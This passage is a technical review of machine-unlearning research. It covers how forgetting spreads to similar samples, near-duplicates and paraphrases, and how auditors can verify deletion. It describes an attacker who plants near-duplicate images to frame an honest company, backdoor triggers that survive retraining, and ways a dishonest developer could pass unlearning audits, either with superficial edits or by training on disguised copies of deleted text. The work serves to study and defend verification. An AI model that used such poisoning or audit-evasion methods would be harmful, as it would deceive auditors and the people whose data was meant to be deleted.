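Chen and colleagues also looked for what predicts the spread. For each unknown detail, they measured how far its log-probability fell during unlearning and correlated this drop with several measures of the detail's connection to the known set. How close two people were in Enron's email network had almost no correlation with the drop (−0.05). Similarity between the model's internal features had a correlation of at most 0.36. Similarity between gradients, measured by their dot product, had a correlation of 0.73 under gradient ascent and 0.55 under negative preference optimisation.

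The gradient result follows from how gradient ascent works. Let L be a sample's training loss, k a known sample and u an unknown one. A small step of size η that raises the loss on k changes the weights from θ to θ + η∇L(k). To a first approximation, the loss on u then changes by

η × ∇L(u) · ∇L(k).

The loss is the negative log-probability of the correct answer, so it rises by the same amount that the log-probability falls. The dot product is therefore the predicted amount of forgetting per unit of step size. The approximation holds only for small steps, but in the experiment it remained informative after many of them.

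The same formula suggests that unlearning a target should spread to its paraphrases, since learning either one probably changes the weights in similar ways. The falls that Xu and colleagues recorded on the paraphrases fit this, as does the finding in *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) that retained samples closer to the forget set in the model's internal features lost more ROUGE-L after unlearning. But an ordinary training step on a paraphrase also lowers the target's loss by the same kind of product, so a retain-set objective that includes paraphrases can work against unlearning by restoring the target.

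### Why the two experiments disagree

This difference in the retain sets probably explains much of the disagreement. In the Enron experiment, the retain set contained news articles, so nothing preserved the unknown details. In the similarity-entailed experiment, most methods protected the paraphrases. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, found that unlearning reduced performance most on questions with the same sentence structure as the forget set, and that including such questions in the retain-set objective preserved that performance.

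Their finding also suggests that the shared template contributed to the spread. One person's email address contains no information about another's birthday or phone number, but every question in the Enron experiment had the same form, and gradient ascent may have taught the model to stop answering questions of that form. The result for shuffled answers supports this explanation. That method randomly re-pairs questions and answers, so most of the pairs it trains on are wrong, yet afterwards the model gave correct details more than twice as often as before, even for the unknown set. It seems to have learned to respond to the template with a private detail, which brought out details it had already memorised.

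A shared template could also explain why the attack restored both sets equally. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports that fine-tuning on sentences with a similar structure consistently brings back forgotten content, even when the topics don't overlap. Fine-tuning on fifty questions in the Enron template would then make the model willing to answer all such questions again. The 53% figures would show that the details had survived in the weights, but would be weak evidence of whether unlearning had affected particular people's details.

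Chen and colleagues measured what the model retained mostly with questions about news and a general knowledge test, neither of which would reveal damage to its answers to other questions in the template. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) compared narrow and broad tests of retention on the instruction-tuned 3B Llama model, which Xu and colleagues also used. Unlearning seemed to work well on the narrow test, but a broader set of retained questions, ranging from the target to distant topics and including questions with similar wording, revealed considerable over-forgetting.

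The scoring also differs. Chen and colleagues count an email address as recovered only if the model gets every character right. ROUGE measures overlap with the original text, so a 600-character answer can lose its essential instruction and still score high. The same damage to a model could therefore look like nearly complete forgetting on the Enron questions and slight forgetting on the PKU ones.

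Other evidence suggests that paraphrases can make unlearning easier. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned three language models on facts about fictitious people, using either one description of each fact or three paraphrases. They applied gradient ascent or task vectors at a range of strengths, and compared how fast the models lost the target facts and the other facts. One of their summary scores is 0.5 if the models lose both at the same rate, and higher if they lose the target facts faster.

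Training on paraphrases gave an equal or better result in 44 of 48 comparisons, although most of the differences were small. In some runs, Wu and colleagues unlearned every description the model had trained on, which amounts to putting the neighbours in the forget set. But the advantage also appeared when they unlearned only one new description of each fact. With gradient ascent on Gemma 2 2B, for example, the score was 0.63 after training on paraphrases and 0.57 after training on single descriptions. Neither unlearning method had a retain-set objective, so nothing protected the remaining paraphrases.

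Xu and colleagues also tested task vectors without a retain-set objective, and in that test the paraphrases did make unlearning less complete. They used 50 paraphrases of long answers, whereas Wu and colleagues used three paraphrases of short facts. Xu and colleagues also compared scores after unlearning without relating them to how much other knowledge the model had lost. Both findings could be correct if a model trained on paraphrases needs stronger unlearning to lose a fact but loses less of its other knowledge.

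## Experiments with duplicates planted by an attacker

In the experiments described so far, researchers planted similar samples to measure their effect. An attacker could also plant them to make an honest company look as if it had ignored a deletion request. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied this attack in *Data Duplication*, before the similarity-entailed test existed. Three of them later worked on that test.

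The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker copies images that are already in the training data and adds the copies, for example by uploading them to a public dataset that the company uses.
2. After training, the attacker asks the company to unlearn the copies.
3. The company does so, and the attacker demands a check. The originals are still in the training data, so the model probably still does well on the copies, and the attacker accuses the company of lying.

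In these experiments, the attacker's copies are the target samples and the originals are the retained neighbours. The similarity-entailed test instead removed the original and kept its altered copies.

### Making near-duplicates

A company can easily find exact copies, so Ye and colleagues also made near-duplicates, which look different from the originals but affect an image classifier in much the same way. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and builds an image from that code. Developers usually train an autoencoder to reproduce its input. Ye and colleagues trained theirs to minimise

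L = ‖E(xᴬ) − E(xⱽ)‖₁ − λ‖xᴬ − xⱽ‖₁,

where xⱽ is the original and xᴬ is the image the autoencoder produces from it. E(x) is the list of features that a public image classifier, MobileNetV2, computes for x in its middle layers, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between two lists. The first term keeps the features close. The second has a minus sign, so the loss falls as the pixels move apart.

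The weight λ sets how much the loss rewards visual difference relative to feature similarity. If λ is 0.1, a candidate with a feature distance of 1 and a pixel distance of 10 has a loss of 1 − 1 = 0. A candidate with distances of 2 and 30 has a loss of 2 − 3 = −1, so training favours it even though its features match less well. The autoencoder can minimise its loss by producing an image unrelated to the original if λ is too large, or by copying its input if λ is close to zero. Ye and colleagues also tried SSIM as the measure of visual difference, but had trouble getting the training to converge.

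### The trigger that survived retraining

Ye and colleagues tested unlearning with a planted trigger, a small pattern that makes the model assign a chosen label. They removed 600 copies from the training data of a small convolutional network, then measured how often the trigger still worked. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in percent. Fisher forgetting is an approximate unlearning method that adds noise to each weight according to how much that weight matters to the forget set.

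| Model | Test accuracy | Trigger success on the removed copies | Trigger success on the retained originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.62 | 99.98 | 99.98 |
| Retrained | 69.65 | 99.96 | 99.96 |
| Fisher forgetting, exact copies | 68.64 | 99.98 | 99.98 |
| Relabelling, exact copies | 11.77 | 1.14 | 79.3 |
| Relabelling, near-duplicates | 11.34 | 9.34 | 99.98 |

Ye and colleagues put the same trigger on the copies and on the originals, which stayed in the retain set. The retrained model learned the trigger from the originals, so even a correct retraining should give a success rate near 100%. The 99.96% success rate they report (99.6% in their text) therefore does not support their conclusion that retraining failed to unlearn the copies.

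The result does not depend on duplication. A trigger is the same pattern on every image, so the retained images only need to contain that pattern. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) studied a case where the developer could identify only 10% of the triggered images. After retraining without those images, the trigger still worked 76–100% of the time. However, when Xu and colleagues tested triggers in 2024 without planting duplicates, retraining reduced the success rate on the removed samples to nearly zero.

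A surviving trigger is much better evidence if nobody else's data carry it. *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) proposed the original version of this check, in which each user secretly picks a random trigger and label. If 5% of users took part and each altered half of their data, 30 test queries were enough to keep the chance of accusing an honest company and the chance of clearing a dishonest one each below 0.1%. Those rates assume honest users, but an attacker could upload images with the same trigger from two accounts and request deletion for only one.

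Relabelling seems to have removed the trigger from the exact copies, but it also cut test accuracy to about 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. A model this inaccurate may stop responding to the trigger simply because it no longer classifies anything properly. The trigger's reported success rates for exact copies, 1.14% on the copies and 79.3% on the originals, also can't both be right if the two sets were really the same, because a model gives identical images identical labels. Ye and colleagues don't explain the difference.

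### Accuracy on the removed copies

Ye and colleagues also compared the retrained model's accuracy on the removed copies with its accuracy on test images. On CIFAR-10, it correctly classified 72.2% of the removed copies, down from 85.8% before unlearning, and 67.8% of the test images. They attribute most of the difference between the removed copies and the test images to the originals still in the training data. The table shows this and other results from retrained models, in percent. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers, and ResNet is a larger standard network.

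| Network and data | Copies removed | Removed copies | Retained originals | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 600 | 72.2 | 86.5 | 67.8 |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 67.8 | 89.5 | 68.0 |
| Small network, SVHN | 600 | 90.3 | 93.7 | 86.5 |
| Small network, SVHN | 2,000 | 90.9 | 95.7 | 87.2 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 600 | 87.2 | 100 | 80.7 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 600 | 100 | 100 | 94.4 |

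An accuracy near 72% on 600 images has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so the 4.4-point gap in the first row is probably not due to chance. But the gap disappeared on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 images, which give a more precise estimate. Ye and colleagues say the larger experiment closely mirrors the smaller one, which is true of SVHN but not of this comparison.

The ResNet gaps are somewhat larger, at 6.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.6 on SVHN. Ye and colleagues consider complex models more vulnerable to duplicates, and describe the 100% score on SVHN as a failure to forget. However, a network that classifies 94.4% of new house numbers correctly would get most of the removed ones right anyway, so only the 5.6-point gap is evidence that the duplicates had an effect.

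The effect of de-duplication is a better point of comparison. Ye and colleagues searched for duplicates by comparing features from another public classifier, VGG16. The search found about half of the near-duplicates, and they removed the matching originals along with the copies. The retrained model scored 75.9% on the removed copies and 68.8% on test images. When they assumed a perfect search and removed every original, the scores were 69.5% and 67.7%, a gap that could be due to chance.

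With no originals left, retained duplicates can't explain a high score. Fisher forgetting still left 83.9% accuracy on the removed copies, far above the retrained model's 69.5%. Relabelling followed by fine-tuning on the remaining data left 75.6%. These results are better evidence of incomplete unlearning than anything Ye and colleagues found while the originals were present. (Removing the originals has a cost too, since an attacker could get someone else's data deleted by copying it.)

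In *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) call this reference the deletion floor. It is the average error that honest retraining leaves on a deleted record. In simulated data, the median floor was 33% of the model's ordinary test error when the deleted record had no relatives, and 4% when one relative stayed in the training data. Low error on a deleted record is therefore normal if a relative remains in the training data.

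An owner could raise the error to satisfy an accuser, but only by making the model less like the one retraining would produce, and Polat and colleagues calculate by how much. If errors run from 0 to 1, the floor is 0.1, and the owner raises the average error to 0.5, then e^ε in the formal definition of unlearning with δ = 0 must be at least 5, which is a very loose match to retraining.

Ye and colleagues extended the attack to federated learning, where many clients train one shared model. When they used gradient ascent to unlearn a malicious client's copies of that model, the shared model's accuracy on MNIST fell from 98% to 18%, but it stayed at 98% when they used retraining instead. In reinforcement learning, making an agent forget a copied environment also reduced its reward in the original environment, except when they retrained the agent.

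### How reconstruction compares

Xu and colleagues call the accuracy measure in the duplication study coarse-grained. It records only whether the model assigned the right label. A trigger gives a much stronger signal, but about the planted pattern rather than the image underneath. A reconstruction gives the auditor a picture to compare with both the target and the retained images.

That comparison would help with Ye and colleagues' near-duplicates, which have similar features but different pixels. If the search found a retained original, the recovered picture should match that original better than it matches the removed copy, and the auditor could see that the retained data explained the result. The masked neighbours in the similarity-entailed test are harder to tell apart from the target because they share most of its pixels. The comparison can't help with exact copies.

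Reconstruction is harder to apply, however, and the theorem behind the search doesn't cover ResNet, which has skip connections. Triggers and accuracy need only the model's outputs, which limits what they can establish. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that for any model, one can build another that has exactly the same outputs and still stores all the original model's internal features. In their trigger experiment, editing a single layer reduced the trigger's success to 1.5–7.8%, but one to ten further training steps restored it. A superficial edit can therefore pass the trigger test, even though an honest retraining can fail it.

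### Accusing an honest owner

Under UnlearnGuard's decision rule, recovering a target both before and after unlearning counts as proof that the company did not unlearn it. Any image close enough to the target counts as a recovery, whichever training image it came from, so a company that retrains honestly can be wrongly accused if its retain set contains near-duplicates of the target.

The rule reflects its designers' distrust of companies. Xu and colleagues assumed that companies would avoid unlearning whenever they could, and Xue and colleagues likewise describe a dishonest provider trying to mislead an honest verifier. In Ye and colleagues' attack, the accuser is dishonest instead. But an honest user whose photograph happens to have a near-duplicate in the training data would get the same result, and could make a false accusation by mistake.

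Even a small share of such cases could make most accusations wrong. Suppose companies receive 1,000 deletion requests, carry out 990 and ignore 10, and the audit catches all 10. If 5% of the honestly deleted samples have a near-duplicate in the retain set, and the auditor recovers 80% of those, about 40 honest deletions also fail the audit. Four out of five accusations would be false, even if the audit made no other mistakes.

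Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, discuss a similar problem in copyright disputes. Someone who claims a model was trained on their work has to show that the evidence would be unlikely if the model had not been trained on it. That requires knowing how a model trained without the work would behave, and Zhang and colleagues ask whether such a model's training data might include something very similar. For example, a model trained without the Harry Potter books would still assign a higher probability to the real text than to a version with the hero renamed, because its training data would include reviews, fan sites and encyclopaedia articles about him.

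In a deletion dispute, the relevant comparison is with a model trained on the owner's actual retain set, including near-duplicates. An auditor who measures the false accusation rate on images without near-duplicates will underestimate it for images that have them. Zhang and colleagues accept the extraction of long verbatim passages as sound evidence that a model was trained on a text. Even that evidence would not be enough in a deletion dispute, since the model could have learned the passage from a retained copy.

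### Evidence that could clear the owner

The most useful evidence is a record of which samples went into each training run. With this record and the data, an auditor can search the retain set for near-duplicates and compare them with the recovered image. The auditor can also train a few reference models on the retain set and run the same reconstruction on each. If the auditor can recover no more about the target from the owner's model than from the reference models, the recovery is not evidence that the owner kept the target.

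A record that the owner writes after the accusation is less convincing, because a developer may be able to invent a plausible training log that leaves out the deleted sample, as Thudi and colleagues' forging experiments showed. The owner can reduce this suspicion by depositing a cryptographic hash of the training set with a third party before each run. A hash is a short code calculated from the data, and finding a different dataset with the same code is practically impossible. But the deposit alone doesn't prove that the owner trained the model on that dataset.

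Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, designed a system in which the model's owner supplies cryptographic proofs that the model came from a particular dataset through an agreed training procedure, that the owner ran the agreed unlearning procedure, and that the deleted record is absent from the new dataset. The system also covers later updates, so the owner can't secretly put the record back. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested it on linear regression, logistic regression and simple neural networks, which are far smaller than most models people would want to audit.

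These proofs would counter Ye and colleagues' attacker because they concern the procedure, not how the model treats the copies. But they apply to individual records, each with its own identifier. If two users submit the same photograph, the system treats it as two records, and the model owner can truthfully prove that one is gone while the other remains. A dishonest owner could therefore add the deleted photograph again under an invented user's name. Eisenhofer and colleagues note that this is hard to distinguish from an honest user submitting the same or a similar photograph, and they leave the problem unsolved.

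## Removing text and retraining: evidence from naturally occurring duplicates

In the experiments so far, researchers added the similar samples on purpose, but text collected from the web already contains many of them. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) deleted passages from ordinary web text, retrained language models from scratch, and tested whether the new models could still complete those passages word for word. When they deleted only exact copies, the new models still completed at least 40% of the passages.

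### The remove-and-retrain experiment

Liu and colleagues used the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, in four sizes from about 0.3 to 2.8 billion weights. Their training data came from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, and contained 33.6 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each size, the experiment had four steps:

1. Train a model on all the data.
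2. Prompt it with the first 25 tokens of every training document. If it continues with exactly the next 25 tokens, those 50 tokens become a target.
3. Move a 50-token window through the training data, and delete the window wherever it shares a run of n consecutive tokens with any target.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the remaining text, and give it the same prompts.

The models always chose the most probable next token, so no completion was a lucky draw.

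With n = 50, the filter deletes only exact copies of a target. As n decreases, it also deletes near-copies and increasing amounts of unrelated text. The table shows the percentage of targets that the retrained models still completed.

| Shared run that triggers deletion | Training text kept | 0.3B model | 0.8B model | 1.6B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copies) | 99.95% | 47.9 | 40.1 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
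| 20 tokens | 99.38% | 9.8 | 9.2 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| 10 tokens | 98.38% | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 5 tokens | 69.05% | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The original 1.6B model completed 151,598 passages. The model retrained after exact filtering still completed about 60,700 of them, and the one retrained after the strictest filtering completed about 1,650.

This test is much harder to pass than one based on ROUGE, since a single wrong token counts as a failure. The retrained models may therefore have partly reproduced some of the passages they failed to complete. Some failures may also come from chance differences between training runs, since even a second model trained on all the data would probably miss some of the targets. The 40% figure may therefore overstate the effect of the deletion.

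### What the retrained models were completing

Liu and colleagues identify three reasons for the surviving completions: near-duplicates of the target, shorter pieces of it that the filter let through, and patterns that are easy to continue. They don't say how many completions each explains. Searching billions of tokens for near-duplicates takes a lot of computation, so they did it for only six randomly chosen passages, two from each of the three weaker filters. All six had near-duplicates within 20 edits, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. One of the six was the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. The exact filter had missed a copy that lacked a comma and had "state" in lower case.

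The random examples they print give a rough idea of the mix. Of the 20 for the exact filter, about 16 are standard text that a website repeats on many pages with a different name or title filled in, such as a notice about the history of a surname. The rest include definitions of dyslexia and the "Internet of Things", which other pages probably copied.

For the 10-token filter, nine of the 20 examples come from pages that print a slide show's title twice. The prompt contains the title, so the model only has to repeat it, and it could have learned this layout from any other page on the same site. Such a completion reveals almost nothing about the deleted page beyond what is in the prompt.

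Most of the examples for the 5-token filter are sequences that anyone could continue, such as the ten times table or an alphabetical index.

### Separating neighbours from predictable text

A model retrained without a passage may still complete it because close copies (neighbours) remain in the data, or because the passage is easy to predict from the prompt. Only the first is leakage through neighbours. An experimenter can distinguish the two by deleting the neighbours as well and retraining again. The model should still complete the passage if it is easy to predict from the prompt.

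The stricter filters also remove text that shares only a run of tokens with a target. For the 1.6B model, going from exact copies to shared runs of 20 tokens removed only another 0.6% of the training text, but completions fell from 40.1% to 8.0%. About four-fifths of the completions that survived exact filtering therefore seem to have depended on retained text that shared a long run of tokens with a target. The 5-token filter is harder to interpret because it deletes 31% of the training text, so the model also gets much less ordinary practice in predicting English.

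Liu and colleagues also used three indicators of predictability: whether the original GPT-2 could complete the surviving passages, whether a model trained on separate web text could, and whether Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro classified them as continuations of a pattern. All three rose as the filter became stricter, which supports the view that predictable patterns make up more of what is left. But the first two can't separate predictability from memorization for a text as widely copied as the Constitution, because those models may also have been trained on copies of it.

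Text written after the model was trained gives a cleaner measure of predictability. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the published training data of OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. Given 50 tokens of context, the model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones. So for short continuations, about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary prediction. When the continuation was 50 tokens long, the model reproduced it for 0.74% of the training passages and for only one newer passage, which turned out not to be new text.

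The 25-token continuations in the retraining experiment fall between these lengths. They are also more formulaic than typical Wikipedia prose, so a fair comparison would need equally formulaic new text. Even then, the comparison couldn't show whether the model had learned a passage from the target or from a near-copy.

### How much a near-copy counts

In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much an altered copy adds to a model's memory of a passage. They generated 200 artificial passages of 100 tokens each. They chose half at random and inserted ten copies of each, one exact and nine altered, into a public-domain book. They then continued training existing language models on 100 such books and ran a membership inference attack on the exact passages. The better a model has memorised the inserted passages, the more easily the attack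 distinguishes them from the half left out.

To put the results on a common scale, they repeated the training with different numbers of exact copies. Their measure, the exact duplicate equivalent (ρ), is the number of exact copies that have the same effect as one altered copy. If ρ is 0.5, two altered copies strengthen the model's memory as much as one exact copy. The first two rows of the table cover four models with 1 to 3 billion weights, and the other rows cover GPT-Neo 1.3B.

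| How the copy differs from the original | ρ |
|---|---|
| 10 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| One random token inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.70 |
| 10% of token pairs in reverse order | 0.53 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

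Paraphrases contribute less to memorization than copies with a few wrong words, even when the wrong words ruin the meaning. Replacing 15 tokens with random ones still gave a ρ of 0.43. Paraphrases that kept more of the original wording contributed more. GPT-4o's kept an average of 73 of the original tokens, and Llama 3's kept 37. Shilov and colleagues conclude that this kind of memory depends mainly on wording, but they caution that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning.

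Paraphrases that each contribute little can still add up. If each of the fifty paraphrases per target in Xu and colleagues' language dataset were worth between 0.13 and 0.34 of an exact copy, together they would be worth between 6.5 and 17 exact copies. This is a rough extrapolation, since Shilov and colleagues never tested more than ten copies.

Their design always kept one exact copy of each passage in the training data, so the results show that near-copies reinforce a memory, but not that they could create one after every exact copy is removed.

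### Learning a text from altered copies alone

Liu and colleagues tested this case with fine-tuning. They chose a social-media post and excerpts from a newspaper article and a company blog, each about 1,000 characters long and too recent for the models to have seen. They made as many as 2,000 altered versions of each text, designed to share no long run of tokens with the original. They then fine-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 0.5 billion to 9 billion weights, on these versions alone.

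Many of the models could then complete the original. When each version had a different random half of its tokens replaced, even the smallest model reproduced the text word for word. Randomly changing the capitalization also generally worked well, but cutting the text into short excerpts mostly failed. Larger models usually did better under the same conditions.

The versions are damaged in different places, like the masked images in the similarity-entailed test, so together they contain the whole text, as the data-processing bound requires. But a search for long shared runs would find nothing.

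Natural data are unlikely to contain hundreds of such versions, because making them requires the original. Liu and colleagues consider the naturally occurring cases mostly harmless and rare. The constructed cases matter more with a dishonest developer, who could delete a text, train on disguised versions of it, and pass an inspection that looks only for matching passages.

### Near-verbatim membership

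Whether a retrained model has really been trained without a passage depends on what counts as the same passage. Cooper and colleagues propose a definition that includes near-copies. Let s be a passage of a given length, let d(y, s) be the distance between s and another passage y of that length, such as the number of token edits, and let ε be a chosen tolerance. The ball around s is

B_ε(s) = {y : d(y, s) ≤ ε},

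and s is a member of the training data if the data contain at least one passage in this ball. If ε is 0, only exact copies count.

Under this definition, a model that completes the Sixth Amendment after learning a copy with a missing comma has memorised a member of its training data. Cooper and colleagues therefore reject the idea that such completions make extraction unreliable evidence of memorisation. They object that Liu and colleagues' data still contained near-duplicates of the supposedly absent passages.

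The objection is valid for the exact filter but not for the 5-token filter. Nine edits to a 50-token passage leave at least 41 of its tokens intact in at most ten runs, so at least one run has five or more tokens. The filter therefore deletes every near-copy within nine edits. The retrained models still completed about 1% of the targets, and the most likely reason in most cases is that the text was predictable. Liu and colleagues also say that many of the passages completed after weaker filtering would be members under another definition, so the two groups disagree more about definitions than about the results.

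The definition would change the forget set for a deletion request. Suppose someone asks a developer to delete a 50-token statement, and the training data also contain a copy with two tokens changed and another with twelve changed. If ε is 0, the developer deletes only the original. If ε is 5, the developer must also delete the first copy but could keep the second, and a model retrained on both copies would no longer count as a correct reference.

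Text outside the ball can still influence the model. Suppose ten copies of a 100-token statement remain, each with a different ten tokens replaced. With ε still at 5, none of them is in the ball, so the statement is not a member. Yet every token of the original survives in nine of the ten copies. By Shilov and colleagues' estimates, the copies would have about the same effect as six exact repetitions. The ball is defined by each copy's distance separately, so it doesn't account for what several copies contain together.

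A larger ε would catch these copies, but it would also catch text about other people. Shilov and colleagues found a series of Wikipedia articles about French communes that follow almost the same template and differ only in the name and a few details. Edit distance treats a changed name like a changed comma, even though the name may determine who the text is about. An ε large enough to remove every altered version of one person's directory entry could also remove many other people's entries.

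### How common near-copies are

In 2022, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel recommended removing duplicates from training data to reduce privacy risks. Some developers now delete exact repeats of 50 tokens or more, but this often misses near-copies.

Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a collection of 627 billion tokens whose creators had already removed nearly identical documents. They selected 100 passages that each appeared about 1,000 times word for word, scanned 5% of the collection for near-copies, and scaled up the counts. On average, each passage had about 4,000 additional near-copies within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Deleting every near-copy that shared a 50-token run with the passage would still leave about 2,500 within 20 edits.

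They chose heavily repeated passages, and don't expect a random passage to have many near-copies. Still, more than 700,000 sequences in the collection appear at least 1,000 times. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) reports that in another collection, The Pile, almost 30% of repeated sequences also had a near-copy with at most four tokens replaced. A press release, a widely quoted statement or a page built from a template may have thousands of near-copies, while a private letter posted once probably has none.

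### How this evidence compares with the constructed datasets

The retraining experiment makes it unlikely that the effect in the similarity-entailed test arises only because neighbours were planted. Liu and colleagues used text as it appears on the web and tested tens of thousands of passages for each model. Xu and colleagues tested three targets in each of their image collections and fifty in their language dataset. Liu and colleagues also retrained their language models from scratch, so traces of the target left by an unlearning method can't explain the surviving completions.

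The experiment still differs from an ordinary deletion request, because someone who wants a web page deleted would expect the whole page to be removed. The experiment removed only 50-token windows and left the rest of each document in place, including any later sentence that repeated part of the target.

The targets were also unusual because the model had already memorised them, and repeated text is especially easy to memorise. If the training documents averaged 1,000 tokens, there were about 34 million of them, and the 1.6B model could complete the openings of fewer than one in 200. The 40% figure applies only to that small group, not to the chance that a randomly chosen document could still be recovered after its deletion.

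Xu and colleagues had better control over the neighbours because they could train with and without them. In web text, a filter strict enough to remove the neighbours also removes other text.

Shilov and colleagues' setup combines real books with a known number of alterations, but it doesn't include a deletion. Leaving out the one exact copy of each passage would add one. The attack would then measure how well a model memorizes a text when trained only on altered copies of it, and how quickly that memorization declines as the alterations increase.

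## Experiments that delete or protect the neighbours

If neighbours keep a deleted sample recoverable, a developer can try to remove them too. Xu and colleagues tested this for images and tried a related repair for language models. Other researchers instead design unlearning methods that protect similar retained samples.

### Deleting the closest images

For images, Xu and colleagues deleted the target together with the retained images most similar to it, then retrained the network. They describe the selection both as the k images with the highest SSIM and as the set

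T(x) = {xₜ in the retain set : SSIM(x, xₜ) ≥ τ},

where x is the target and τ is a threshold. In practice the two rules differ. A fixed k removes the same number of images even when the target has no near-copies, whereas a fixed τ removes however many reach the threshold.

The experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST deleted 3, 5, 7 or 10 neighbours. The SSIM between the recovered image and the target fell gradually as more neighbours were deleted. With five deleted, which was also the number of planted copies, the recovered image no longer resembled the target. On Fashion-MNIST, deleting five neighbours lowered accuracy by 0.5% compared with deleting the target alone.

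Deleting three of the five copies leaves two. At the MNIST masking rate of 30%, a given block is missing from both only 0.3² = 9% of the time, so together they still show about 91% of the target. The expected cosine similarity between their average and the target is 0.91, compared with 0.96 for all five copies. Deleting neighbours therefore protects the target only if the search finds nearly all of them.

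The 0.5% loss is close to a best case. If the SSIM ranking put the planted copies first, the network lost only damaged versions of the target. A difference this small could also come from the random starting weights. The runs with seven and ten neighbours would better show how much accuracy deletion sacrifices, because there the rule also deletes images that nobody planted. A class with one target and five copies has 44 ordinary images, and deleting ten neighbours could remove five of those, or 11%. Xu and colleagues give no accuracy for these runs.

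They also knew how many copies there were, which a company would not. SSIM compares images position by position, so it can miss neighbours that are out of alignment. For example, if a strip of four pixels has brightness 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4, shifting the pattern by one pixel gives 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8, and the SSIM drops from 1 to about −1. Photographs vary more smoothly than this, but a crop or a slight rotation could still put a picture of the same person below the threshold.

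### Unlearning with noise and paraphrases

For language models, Xu and colleagues extended existing unlearning methods instead of deleting the neighbours and fine-tuning again. Their extension has three parts:

1. **Noise.** A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The method replaces a hidden state h with h + γξ, where ξ is random noise and γ sets its strength. The model then computes its word probabilities from the altered state, so that unlearning should affect a region around the target rather than a single point.
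2. **Paraphrases.** The developer generates m paraphrases of the target and unlearns them too, with the same kind of noise.
3. **A drift penalty.** This is the retain-set penalty that some of the ordinary methods already use to keep the model's word probabilities close to the original ones.

The combined loss is

L = α₁L_target + α₂L_paraphrases + α₃L_drift,

where L_paraphrases is an average over the m paraphrases. Xu and colleagues write out the first two terms for gradient ascent, but print the ordinary training loss, −Σ log p(token | preceding tokens). Minimising that would teach the model the target, so the sign has to be flipped. The error doesn't affect the reported experiments, which extend negative preference optimisation and random-answer fine-tuning. With random answers, the printed sign is correct, because the model is supposed to learn the random answer.

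They set every α to 1. For the 1B Llama model, γ was 0.618, and they extended the versions of both methods that also train on the remaining data. For the 3B model, γ was 0.318, and they extended random-answer fine-tuning with and without that extra training. The version without it also had no drift penalty.

After the extended methods, the models' replies to the paraphrased questions scored almost the same ROUGE as before fine-tuning, while the ordinary methods left the scores higher. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, differed only slightly between the ordinary and extended versions. Xu and colleagues report the ROUGE scores for the neighbours' questions, not the target's own, so the scores show that the neighbours' influence fell but don't directly show that the target became harder to recover.

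As in the held-out experiment, the public model's score is too low a target. The counterpart of the image repair would be a model fine-tuned on only the 2,450 unrelated pairs, which might well score higher than the public model. If so, the extended methods removed more than deleting every neighbour would have.

Noise alone worked poorly. On the 1B model it left the paraphrase scores well above the public model's, and Xu and colleagues found the result too sensitive to γ for the method to be practical. The reason may be that hidden states in this model have 2,048 dimensions, and a random direction in so large a space is almost perpendicular to any particular one, with a typical cosine of 1/√2048 ≈ 0.02. Random noise therefore barely moves a hidden state towards a given paraphrase, whereas generated paraphrases supply the relevant directions. Strengthening the noise also moves the hidden state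 further in every other direction, which may damage unrelated answers.

Xu and colleagues don't state how many paraphrases they used for unlearning, or whether these were separate from the 50 per target that they had put in the training data and used as test questions. If the two sets overlap, unlearning was applied to some of the test questions, and a low score shows only that it works on the samples it is applied to. Even if the sets are separate, paraphrases from the same program and prompt might be nearly identical. A clean test would unlearn 25 of the 50 paraphrases and score the model on the other 25, or have a different model write the test questions.

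If the remaining data include the training paraphrases, the drift penalty also counteracts the second term, just as the retain-set objectives counteracted the ordinary methods. The low final scores suggest either that the second term outweighed the penalty or that Xu and colleagues left the paraphrases out of the penalty.

### Protecting the neighbours

Sometimes the developer wants to keep the neighbours. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) gives the example of a collection with both offensive and ordinary comments about the same group of people. A developer who wants a model to forget the offensive comments would not want a similarity threshold to remove the ordinary ones too.

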